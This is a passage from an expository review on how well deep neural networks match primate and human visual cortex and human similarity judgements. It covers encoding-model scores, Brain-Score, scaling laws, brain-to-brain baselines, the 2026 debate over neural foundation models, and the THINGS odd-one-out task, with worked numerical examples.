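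The result was striking because researchers used neural data only to fit the final map, after the network's features had been set. Learning to recognise objects despite changes in position, size and background appeared to be enough to push a network towards features like those of IT cortex. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score later used the same kind of comparison to rank networks publicly.

Encoding models for people needed far more images than a normal scanning study provides, and the Natural Scenes Dataset supplied them. Researchers scanned each volunteer in a high-field scanner for 30 to 40 sessions over about a year. Each person saw 9,000 to 10,000 different photographs of everyday scenes, most of them unique to that person and the rest shown to everyone. Researchers can fit a separate map for each person and test it on the shared photographs.

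The trend that Yamins and colleagues found became less informative as data improved and researchers tested many more networks. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, note that modern networks with many different architectures and training procedures predict neural responses about equally well. The same networks can differ clearly on other tests, such as how they behave on corrupted images or how well they agree with human judgements of similarity. Storrs and colleagues also point out that architecture, training task and fitting could each explain the remaining differences in score. Researchers can't easily separate these causes by comparing ready-made networks, because two such networks usually differ in several ways at once.

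This convergence may mean that many different networks can learn the brain's features, which one could take as good news. It could also mean that the test is too easy to reveal how the networks differ.

### A high score without the concept

Suppose a voxel responds only to animals, and a network has a feature for fur but none for animals. Out of 100 photographs, 50 show animals, of which 45 are furry. Five of the other 50 also contain fur, on a coat or a rug. Fur and animals then correlate at 0.8, so the fur feature alone explains 0.8², or 64%, of the voxel's repeatable variance. Testing on new photographs from the same source would not reveal the mismatch, because fur and animals will appear together about as often.

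A real layer would have many such stand-ins. Perhaps it also has features for eyes, rounded outlines and grassy backgrounds. If each one agrees with the animal category on 90% of photographs, as fur does, and their errors are independent, then *k* of them together explain this share of the variance:

0.64k / (1 + 0.64(k − 1))

Two features explain 78%, and ten explain 95%. A study that found 95% would probably report that the network had nearly reached the noise ceiling.

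For these photographs, a network with ten such features represents animals in the sense that it carries the information, since a weighted sum of its units recovers the category. But the regression computed that sum, and perhaps nothing in the network does. The sum would also misclassify shorn sheep and plush toys, while the voxel in the example would still respond to real animals.

The map's flexibility adds to the problem. Storrs and colleagues found that fitting helped even untrained networks. A network with random weights still has features that depend on the image, and fitting can combine them to predict brain activity. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a better baseline than zero.

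### Equal scores from different errors

Canatar and colleagues worked out mathematically where a regression score comes from. Their theory breaks a network's activations into patterns across the images, each uncorrelated with the rest. Pattern *i* has two numbers attached to it. The first, λᵢ, is how strongly the network's activations vary along the pattern. The second, Wᵢ, is the share of the brain's response variance that lies along it. With *p* training images, the error on new images is

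E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ × κ² / [(1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²]

where κ and γ depend on the penalty, the number of images and the whole set of λ values, and are the same for every pattern. The fit learns strong patterns first. If pλ is nine times κ for one pattern and equal to κ for another, the second keeps 25 times as much of its initial error. A network therefore predicts well when the brain's variance lies along patterns that are strong in the network. Weak patterns need more images, so the ranking of networks can change with the size of the training set.

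Canatar and colleagues checked the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks. For V4 and IT cortex, they used recordings of responses to 3,200 images, fitting on 60% and testing on the rest. Predicted errors matched measured errors with an R² of 0.97 in both areas. For V1 and V2, they had responses to only 135 images of textures, and R² was 0.9.

They then summarised how the error spreads over the patterns using a radius R = √(Σeᵢ²) and a dimension D = (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ², where eᵢ is the error from pattern *i*. The total error is R√D. Two networks can have the same total error of 0.4 but different radii and dimensions. If one has an error of 0.1 on each of four patterns, its radius is 0.2 and its dimension is 4. If the other has all its error on a single pattern, its radius is 0.4 and its dimension is 1. This difference matters for the question of shared concepts because the second network may lack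 something altogether, while the first is only slightly wrong about four things.

Canatar and colleagues found such differences in actual networks. They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The two kinds predicted V2, V4 and IT cortex about equally well, but the errors of the adversarially trained networks were concentrated in fewer patterns. Still, networks with the same score differed less than the researchers had expected, and they could not tell whether this was due to the networks' designs or to the mathematics.

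They also used the formula to test what training contributes. They combined the λ values of a trained network with the W values of an untrained network with the same design, and vice versa, and calculated the error for each combination. For IT cortex, the trained network's W values lowered the error with either set of λ values. Training had therefore aligned the network's strong patterns with the cortex's responses, not merely spread its activity over more patterns. I think this is among the better evidence in the section, though it relies on a single set of recordings for IT cortex and a theory that treats the brain's responses as free of noise.

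### Does dimensionality explain the scores?

A network's effective dimensionality measures how evenly its variance spreads over its patterns. The usual formula is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The eleven-feature network has an effective dimensionality of 19²/91, or about 4, because one feature has much more variance than the others. If all eleven features had equal variance, it would be 11. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (first posted in 2022), Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict activity in visual cortex better.

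A network with more dimensions might score well only because it gives the regression more features to use, a few of which happen to help predict brain activity. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry, arguing that searching for the highest regression score may not teach us much about the brain. But cortex may also represent images in many dimensions, in which case a network that compresses them into a few would miss part of how the brain represents them.

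Canatar and colleagues found no good correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in their data. In their theory, the two need not correlate because dimensionality depends only on the λ values, which can be spread over hundreds of features unrelated to the brain's. So high dimensionality may help a network whose features are already relevant, but it can't produce a good score by itself. Chen and Bonner (2025) report in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that reducing a network to fewer than 10 dimensions, all shared with many other networks, had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

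### Replacing the brain with a known network

These arguments all concern what a score *could* mean. To test whether scores pick out the right model, researchers need a case where they know the right answer, which they don't for a brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore replaced the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They treated its activations as neural recordings and scored candidate networks against them, using linear encoding models and centred kernel alignment among other methods. They could then check whether the candidate with the matching architecture scored highest.

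Success varied a good deal and depended heavily on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as which images the researchers used. The scores were also a poor guide to broader design principles, such as which general family the hidden network belonged to.

A brain is a harder case than the stand-in used in this experiment. The researchers could record from the stand-in as they pleased, and one of the candidate networks had the right type of architecture. No existing network has the architecture of a primate's visual system, so the highest-scoring network in a study of a real brain is at most the least wrong candidate. However, the experiment tested whether the method could identify architecture, and two networks with different architectures could learn the same features. The method might then fail to tell them apart because they really are similar. The experiment is therefore strong evidence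 against inferring the brain's wiring from a score, but weaker evidence against inferring shared features.

### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the form of the inference. Researchers in the field accept that if a network does what the brain does, it will predict brain activity. When they find that a network predicts brain activity, they conclude that it does what the brain does. This mistake, called affirming the consequent, is like taking a wet street as proof that it rained.

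The inference would be valid if the first premise were reversed, so that any network that predicts the brain does what the brain does. Guest and Martin argue that the field cannot accept this reversed premise. Cognitive scientists generally hold that different mechanisms can carry out the same function, as a spring and a pendulum can both keep time. Also, if prediction guaranteed a shared mechanism, a network that clearly works differently from a brain could not predict its activity. Yet networks with clear differences, such as superhuman memory, often predict brain activity well, and researchers don't stop using them as models because of those differences.

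They propose that a researcher first say which mechanism produces an ability, then build a model that has that mechanism, and only then compare the model with the brain. A match would then support a claim the researcher had already made. Guest and van Rooij (2026), in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, go further and reject numerical prediction as a standard for computational models of the mind. In their view, such models connect theory with data, and researchers are wrong to confuse them with statistical models that only fit the data.

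The natural reply is that science rarely proceeds by deduction. A wet street doesn't prove rain, but it makes rain more likely. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that affirming the consequent fails as deduction while learning from experience is inductive. Bayes' rule says how far a result should move someone's opinion:

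odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false)

How much a high score supports the claim that a network shares the brain's features depends on how often networks without those features would score as high. Suppose someone gives the claim a 20% chance, and a high score would occur 90% of the time if the claim were true. If networks without the brain's features would get such a score only 10% of the time, observing it raises the probability of the claim to 69%. If they would get it 75% of the time, the same score raises the probability only to 23%.

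This reply rebuts the charge that prediction is no evidence at all, but it also shows that some predictions are very weak evidence. A high score barely supports the claim that the brain works like one particular architecture, because rival architectures predict about as well and the ratio is therefore close to one. The evidence is much stronger for the claim that training on photographs produces features related to those of IT cortex. Storrs and colleagues found that untrained networks do clearly worse on IT, even after fitting, which counts against the obvious alternative that any network with the right architecture would predict IT equally well.

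Another rival explanation is that training could produce many stand-ins for a concept, such as fur and eyes for animals. A network with those stand-ins would also score well on ordinary photographs. Since shared concepts and stand-ins predict the same result, more photographs of the same kind would not separate the two explanations. Guest and Martin's advice is useful here even to someone who rejects their logic, because a researcher who has said in advance that a voxel responds to animals, and not to fur, knows which images to try next.

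### The debate of November 2026

Recent models have made the gap between prediction and explanation harder to ignore. Several groups now use brain recordings to train foundation models, which are large networks that learn from a broad body of data and are then applied to many tasks. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduced TRIBE v2, which predicts people's brain activity from video, sound and language. Its developers used more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, and report that it is several times as accurate as traditional linear encoding models, including for people and tasks that were new to it.

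The network of Yamins and colleagues learned its features without brain data, so its match with IT cortex was evidence of convergence. Because a model that learns from brain recordings throughout can copy the brain's responses, its success can't show that artificial networks arrive at human concepts by themselves.

On 11 November 2026, the *Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debate whether predicting neural responses brings a model closer to explaining the brain, and whether an explanation must also include the body. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such models will keep improving with more brain data. The article lists Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among those that released or began building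 one in 2026.

A predictive model can be useful because researchers can experiment on it. They can show it millions of images, silence parts of it, or use it to design images that drive chosen neurons, then test the most interesting results in an animal. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that nobody built pretrained models to explain the brain, but argues that researchers can perturb and modify them much as biologists do with laboratory animals. Researchers have already used a predictive model of mouse visual cortex, a "digital twin", to discover a rule about wiring (Stanford Medicine, 2025). Neurons are more likely to connect with neurons that respond to the same stimulus, such as the colour blue, than with neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field.

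Sceptics doubt that a network nobody understands is a good way to explain the brain. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, ask whether foundation models will transform brain science, and Pavlick put the worry bluntly in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), saying, "You can’t explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts Hodgkin and Huxley's equations with AlphaFold. The equations describe a neuron's electrical pulse with four variables, and they both predicted its shape and explained it through the flow of sodium and potassium. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, is extremely accurate but gives people no explanation they can reason with. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* questions whether models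 with so many parameters will ever yield a description as compact as Newton's laws.

The mouse result is a partial answer to this. The wiring rule can be stated in one sentence, and someone who has never seen the model can understand and test it. So a model that no one fully understands can lead to an explanation, as long as people extract a claim from it and check that claim against the animal. But a model could become much more accurate without producing another such rule.

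We are further from knowing whether models of the brain need a body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with the bodies they inhabit, and that models which leave the body out will misrepresent what brains do. Networks with no body already predict a good part of the activity in IT cortex, but the monkeys in these experiments sat still while images flashed in front of them, and the people lay in a scanner. Those conditions remove most of what a body could contribute, so we can't tell from a good score whether vision in a moving animal needs a different kind of model.

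## Do more capable networks come closer to the brain?

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks which categorised objects better also tended to predict responses in IT cortex better. If that trend had continued, ordinary progress in AI would have brought networks closer to the brain and reduced ontology mismatch in vision without anyone working on it. The contravariance principle gives a theoretical reason to expect such a trend. Fewer designs can solve a hard task than an easy one, so systems that solve hard tasks should have more in common. The Platonic representation hypothesis, that capable networks converge on one representation of the world, is another reason to expect it.

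Researchers have since scored many hundreds of networks on how well they match the brain. Most studies find that as networks become more capable, the match improves quickly at first and then levels off, and one finds that it eventually gets worse.

### How Brain-Score ranks networks

*Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2020) argued for combining experiments from many laboratories into one suite of tests, so that a model has to account for vision as a whole. Its example is Brain-Score, a public website where each benchmark consists of a set of recordings and a fixed procedure for scoring a network against them. Researchers can run some benchmarks themselves, but they have to submit a network to the site to get its scores on the rest. According to the site's home page, *Integrative Benchmarks*, the leaderboard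 ranks networks by their average score on all the benchmarks, of which there are dozens. Adding a benchmark changes every network's average, so a rank is hard to interpret without knowing when it was recorded.

Five of the benchmarks appear in Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. Two use the responses of 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 to 315 images of textures. Two more use the responses of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT cortex to 2,560 images of objects. For each area, a linear regression learns from 90% of the images and predicts the responses to the other 10%. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over ten splits. For the fifth benchmark, which compares behaviour, a simple classifier learns to name objects from the network's activations, and the score measures how closely its confusions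 between objects match those of primates. Gokce and Schrimpf divided each score by its highest possible value and averaged the five.

Researchers also have to choose which layer of the network to compare with each brain area. Brain-Score uses the layer that fits best. Choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to inflate the result, especially for deep networks, which have more layers to choose from. Gokce and Schrimpf had used the same data to choose layers and to score them, so they checked for this inflation by comparing their scores with those on Brain-Score's private data. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly.

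The Algonauts challenge is a recurring contest to predict people's responses across the whole brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it began with still images and later moved to films. The 2025 round used films with sound and speech, and TRIBE, the predecessor of TRIBE v2, won it. Like TRIBE v2, the entries learn from brain recordings, so the results don't show whether networks become more brain-like without such training.

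### Decline, plateau or steady improvement?

The original paper on *Brain-Score* reported that the link between accuracy and brain scores weakened once networks reached 70% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object categories. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the link had since reversed among the highest-scoring networks on Brain-Score at each level of accuracy. As accuracy rose to about 70%, these networks explained more of the activity in IT cortex, reaching about half of the variance. Beyond that point, more accurate networks explained less.

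They repeated the test with recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural photographs. They scored hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library of image networks, and compared their accuracy with that of people who had labelled the same photographs. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. The pattern reversed again. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was one of the four, matched IT cortex no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed for phones. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with a better match. Among the more accurate ones, differences in size, depth, architecture or training data did not explain how well they matched.

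Linsley and colleagues suspect that the best classifiers use cues that primates don't. They had asked people to highlight the parts of each photograph that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched them much less closely, in some cases because they relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Training networks to use the same parts of the image as people also improved their predictions of IT cortex. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the trend alone, because the researchers changed the networks' strategy and the match to IT changed with it.

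To avoid the confounds of ready-made networks, Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 of their own, varying the number of weights separately from the number of images. The smallest training sets had one image per category. They then fitted a curve to the neural scores and another to the behavioural scores:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The curves give these values:

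| Operations in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²³ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested, which matters most for the bottom row and for the prediction that behaviour will eventually match perfectly. Still, more training keeps making a network's mistakes more like a primate's long after its match with the recordings has nearly stopped improving, and the same happened with networks that learned without labels. Extra images helped more than extra weights. With ten times the computation, the best match comes from using five times as many images and only twice as many weights.

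The group's newest study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), used eight data sets from monkeys and people. The recordings came from electrodes, fMRI, and EEG and MEG, which pick up electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. Brain scores levelled off with more training in every kind of recording. But they kept rising with the number of images used to fit the regression, which had the largest effect of anything the researchers varied. For four of the data sets, the fitted curve approaches a perfect score, although the actual scores were all below 0.5. A plateau at 0.48 is therefore partly due to the small number of images used to fit the regression.

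Researchers also trained networks directly on brain recordings. This raised one network's average brain score only from 0.529 to 0.535, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Among networks not trained on recordings, more accurate ones tended to have higher brain scores. The gains were small among the most accurate networks, but the trend did not reverse. However, these scores are averages over many brain areas and data sets, so they could hide a decline in the scores for IT cortex.

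The most optimistic result comes from *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared 630 networks with fMRI recordings of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA) across 180 regions of cortex. The 594 vision networks received the dataset's photographs, and the 36 language models received captions. In both groups, networks that performed better aligned more closely with the brain (a correlation of 0.53 for vision and 0.89 for language), but the gains in alignment got smaller as performance rose.

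Larger networks tend to perform better, so size could produce some of this correlation. A 2026 summary of the same work, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, corrects for size, which lowers the correlations to 0.31 for vision and 0.54 for language. By that estimate, performance accounts for about 10% of the remaining variation in alignment among vision networks. The language result is based on just 36 models, many from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than 36 unrelated models would.

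According to the summary, the top language models also reached the noise ceiling in 88% of regions. This is surprising because the people in the scanner were looking at pictures, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. If text alone does that well, the measure probably reflects broad similarities in what the scenes are about.

Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training. Vision networks reached about 85% of their final alignment a fifth of the way through, and language models levelled off after about a tenth of training, before their test scores had improved much. In a statistical test of whether each quantity helps to forecast the other, early alignment predicted later performance in nine cases out of ten, and early performance predicted later alignment in three. Shen and colleagues conclude that brain-like representations may help networks become capable.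 But a quantity that rises early often helps to forecast one that rises later, whether or not it contributes to the later rise. The timing also suggests that most of what a network learns later, including much of what makes it capable, brings it little closer to the brain.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Networks | Brain data | Measure | As networks improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | hundreds of ready-made networks | monkey IT cortex | linear prediction | match rises, then falls |
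| Gokce and Schrimpf | over 600 trained for the study | four monkey visual areas | linear prediction | match levels off |
| Gokce and colleagues | the same, plus ready-made networks | eight data sets, monkeys and people | linear prediction | match levels off |
| Shen and colleagues | 630 ready-made networks | whole human cortex | CKA | match rises, more and more slowly |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because accuracy and brain score can correlate positively overall even if brain scores fall among the most accurate networks. Imagine six networks with accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and brain scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Brain scores fall above 70% accuracy, but the correlation across all six networks is still 0.76. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues took their vision networks from TIMM, as Linsley and colleagues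 did for their second test.

The recordings also used different images. The monkeys in the Brain-Score data saw objects against unrelated backgrounds, whereas the people in the scanner saw everyday scenes, where the background often reveals what else is there. A network that has learned to rely on the background would therefore be at a disadvantage on the monkey data. Averaging over 180 regions also gives IT cortex little influence on the result.

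The measures also differ. A regression can find and reweight weak features, while CKA depends mostly on strong ones. According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA can also be spuriously high, depending on how many features a system has relative to the number of images. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites two studies that used representational similarity analysis (RSA). In one, neither scale nor architecture much improved the match with human similarity judgements. In the other, more complex models matched human brain activity less well.

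It is still unclear whether the decline above 70% is a general property of networks or specific to a few sets of recordings from monkey IT cortex. The most useful test would be to score the same networks on monkeys' and people's responses to the same photographs, using both regression and CKA. The Triple-N recordings now make this possible, since the macaques saw photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Even that test would leave out the most capable AI systems, because researchers need a network's activations to score it and companies rarely release them for their best models.

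### Different measures, different winners

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when everything else is the same. Suppose a patch of cortex has only one of the weak features from the earlier eleven-feature network, this time a feature for animals. The network scores 1 with regression but only about 0.10 with CKA, because the animal feature is a weak one among eleven. A second network has only the fur feature, which correlates with the animal feature, and scores 0.64 with both measures. It therefore ranks below the first network on regression but above it on CKA, even though it lacks the animal feature.

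This happens with real networks as well. Höfling and colleagues point to two studies in which different measures ranked the same models inconsistently. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues posted one in 2024 and revised it in July 2026. The other, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024), found that Brain-Score's neural and behavioural measures agree poorly and sometimes correlate negatively.

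An average over measures that disagree is hard to interpret. On Gokce and Schrimpf's curves, increasing compute from 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations raises the neural score by about 0.03 and the behavioural score by about 0.18. In an average of four brain areas and one behavioural test, behaviour would account for about three fifths of the total gain. A network could therefore rank higher on such an average mainly because its mistakes became more like those of humans, while its match with the neural recordings hardly changed.

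### Comparing one brain with another

It is also unclear how high a score needs to be. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting similarity scores. The noise ceiling is a demanding standard because it compares a brain with itself on repeated showings. Even another brain of the same species would usually fall short of it.

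In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose judging a network's similarity to brains against the similarity of brains to each other. Researchers choose a measure and calculate the distance between every pair of animals, then between the network and each animal. The network passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the network's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole organism would have to pass the same kind of test on behaviour.

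Suppose that, after correction for noise, one monkey's brain predicts another's with a score of 0.60 and a network scores 0.54. The network has reached 90% of what another monkey achieves, although its score is well below the maximum of 1. Feather and colleagues report about 90% for the IT recordings that Brain-Score uses, for human fMRI responses to natural images and for mouse visual cortex. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, the best models predicted activity much less well than another animal's brain did.

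This offers another possible explanation for the plateau, though not for a decline. Neural scores may have stopped rising partly because networks already score close to the level of another monkey, in which case the recordings can no longer help much in telling which network is better.

Failing to find a difference in this test is weak evidence that there is none, especially with few animals, and two monkeys make only one pair. The test's standard also varies between brain areas. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compared the same area in different animals, using a version of CKA that corrects for the small number of recorded neurons. The similarity was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT cortex. By this measure, the similarity a network must reach is lowest in IT, the area most closely tied to object concepts.

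### Ties at the top

Höfling and colleagues applied the brain-to-brain standard to 47 image and video networks, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching 1,102 three-second video clips. Twenty-six of the networks shared an architecture and were trained on the same four million indoor scenes, but on different tasks. The others included object classifiers, networks trained without labels, CLIP, and V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. For each of 19 visual regions, they used 1,000 of the clips to choose each network's best layer, then scored that layer on the other 102 with both RSA and linear prediction.

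V-JEPA 2 networks scored highest overall on both measures. CLIP and VGGT, a network that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, came close despite having different training data, goals and architectures. Höfling and colleagues resampled the ten people to get a 95% confidence interval for the top network's average score, and counted every network whose score fell inside it as tied. Most brain regions had several tied networks.

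The best networks matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain level in almost every region when scored by linear prediction, but not when scored by RSA. By RSA, one of the V-JEPA 2 networks reached 86% of that level in V6, which is outside the ventral stream. Its lowest score, 30%, was in the fusiform face complex, a late ventral region where one would look for concepts. The network therefore passed on linear prediction and clearly failed on RSA, with the same people and clips.

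Even the pass depends on a lenient standard, which is how well one person's scan predicts another's. It predicts badly because a single person's scan is noisy. Averaging nine people's scans and comparing the average with the tenth person's scan gives a substantially higher standard, which Höfling and colleagues think may be a more meaningful target.

### Alignment pattern analysis

To separate the tied networks, Höfling and colleagues compared each one with all 19 brain regions at once. They took one person's activity in a region such as V1 and scored its similarity to each of the 19 regions in another person. These 19 scores form the region's alignment pattern. They computed a pattern for each network layer in the same way and measured how brain-like it was by correlating it with the region's pattern.

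An invented example with four regions shows what this adds:

| Compared with another person's | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Networks A and B both score 0.5 for V1, so a ranking on that region would tie them. But A's pattern of scores across regions correlates perfectly with that of human V1, while B's correlation is about −0.08. B matches every region about equally well, so its V1 score is little evidence of a particular resemblance to V1. The correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so A's is perfect even though its scores are half as high as a person's. A network therefore has to do well on both the ordinary score and the pattern.

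The brain patterns were very similar from person to person and differed between regions. For six regions, they also resembled a map of the physical connections between brain areas, based on scans of 1,065 other people, more closely than expected by chance. None of the 47 networks reproduced the patterns as well as another brain did. The networks with the highest ordinary scores often had less brain-like patterns than other networks, and the V-JEPA 2 networks did badly in most regions. Far fewer networks had both a top score and a pattern among the most brain-like.

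Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can predict a region well without being a good model of how the region works. They argue that V1's features should not be enough to predict later areas well, because features become more complex along the pathway. However, a network layer that contains all of V1's features along with many others can fail the pattern test because it matches later regions too well. Failing in this way shows that the layer represents more than V1 does, but it may still contain V1's features.

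Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, examined which parts of a brain region's activity a network predicts. They used the responses of eight people to 515 photographs and identified the dimensions of each region's activity that recurred when a person saw the same photograph again. They measured how well predictions from another person's brain or from a network recovered each dimension. Predictions from other people's brains recovered about 96% of the leading dimension and, in a weighted average, 87% of the first ten. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained copy of it predicted a region about equally well but recovered different dimensions. The study covered only V1 to V4, so it doesn't show how often networks with equal scores differ in this way in IT cortex.

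## Do networks sort objects as people do, and can training make them?

Researchers can study concepts by asking people which objects are alike, which is more direct than inferring it from spikes or blood flow in brain recordings. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells them what "alike" means, so their choice depends on which properties they find important. The task also avoids a problem with ratings, where two people who agree about which objects are alike may use a ten-point scale differently.

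Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, all with ordinary English names, such as "cat" or "candelabra". Researchers have gathered 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among three objects from 12,340 people. These choices cover less than half a percent of the more than one billion possible triplets, so a model of how people choose has to predict the rest.

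### From choices to dimensions

The usual model gives each object *i* a list of weights xᵢ, with one weight for each dimension, such as "animal-related" or "round". The similarity of two objects is the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ, which multiplies their weights dimension by dimension and adds up the results. For a triplet *i*, *j* and *k*, the probability that a person treats *i* and *j* as the similar pair, and so picks *k* as the odd one out, is

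p(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

An invented example with two dimensions, "mammal" and "background", shows how this can happen. Suppose a fox and a starfish are photographed against similar backgrounds. For a person, the fox and a cat each have a weight of 1.5 on "mammal", the fox and the starfish each have 0.5 on "background", and all other weights are zero. For a network, the nonzero weights are swapped, with 0.5 on "mammal" and 1.5 on "background".

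| Similar pair | Odd one out | Person: dot product | Person: probability | Network: dot product | Network: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox and cat | starfish | 2.25 | 81% | 0.25 | 11% |
| fox and starfish | cat | 0.25 | 11% | 2.25 | 81% |
| starfish and cat | fox | 0 | 8% | 0 | 8% |

For the person, the three exponentials are 9.49, 1.28 and 1, and 9.49 is 81% of their sum. The network's answer differs because it has the same features as the person but in different proportions. Storrs and colleagues suspected the same cause when they compared networks with IT cortex.

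Choices have a noise ceiling too. If people pick the starfish 81% of the time, a model that always picks it will be wrong 19% of the time. Many triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, divide people more evenly. Researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and used them to estimate a ceiling of about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

To find the dimensions, researchers give every object random weights on many dimensions, say 150, then adjust the weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the rule. This doesn't determine the dimensions, because the rule depends only on dot products, and rotating all the objects' lists of weights together doesn't change those. The two box machines had the same problem, since width and height gave the same similarities as area and elongation.

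Weights can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another. A penalty also pushes most weights towards zero, so that only a few dimensions describe each object. Researchers drop dimensions that apply to hardly any objects. For each remaining dimension, they show people the pictures with the highest weights and ask them to name the dimension.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, recovered 68 dimensions from the 4.7 million choices, which together captured 91% of the explainable variance in how similar people find the objects. The number of dimensions means little, since the same method found 45 in an earlier, smaller set of choices. The names of the dimensions also depend on the two constraints. The researchers assumed, reasonably, that people think of an object in terms of a few properties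 it has, and they built this assumption into the method rather than discovering it in the data.

### What makes a network's choices more human

An image classifier can't take the test directly, so researchers give it the three photographs, compute the similarity between each pair of representations, and count the object outside the most similar pair as the network's choice.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, ran this test on a wide range of networks to find out what makes their choices human-like. ImageNet accuracy barely predicted how human-like a network's choices were (the correlation was only 0.1), and neither did the number of weights. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective made about equally human-like choices, even when their ImageNet accuracy differed a good deal. Changing the objective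 while keeping the architecture fixed made a substantial difference.

Among networks that learn without labels, some learn only to give two altered copies of a photograph similar representations. Others also learn to give different photographs dissimilar representations. The second group agreed better with people, although the first group did better on ImageNet. Training data also mattered. Networks trained on images with captions, or on a much larger and more varied set of labelled images than ImageNet, came closest to people overall.

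By contrast, Gokce and Schrimpf found that a network's confusions between objects become steadily more like a primate's with more training. A network can apparently make more human-like mistakes in naming objects without grouping them in a more human-like way.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how much of the gap came from proportions. They fitted a linear transformation W to some of the human choices, replaced each representation x with Wx, and tested the result on objects left out of the fitting. In the fox example, a W that triples "mammal" and divides "background" by three would make the network match the person. In real networks, W substantially improved the match with human choices. The same W also improved the match with two other sets of human judgements, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar objects were close together.

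Even after the transformation, the best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, below the 64% reached by dimensions fitted directly to human choices. These networks scored about the same although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images alone would help much.

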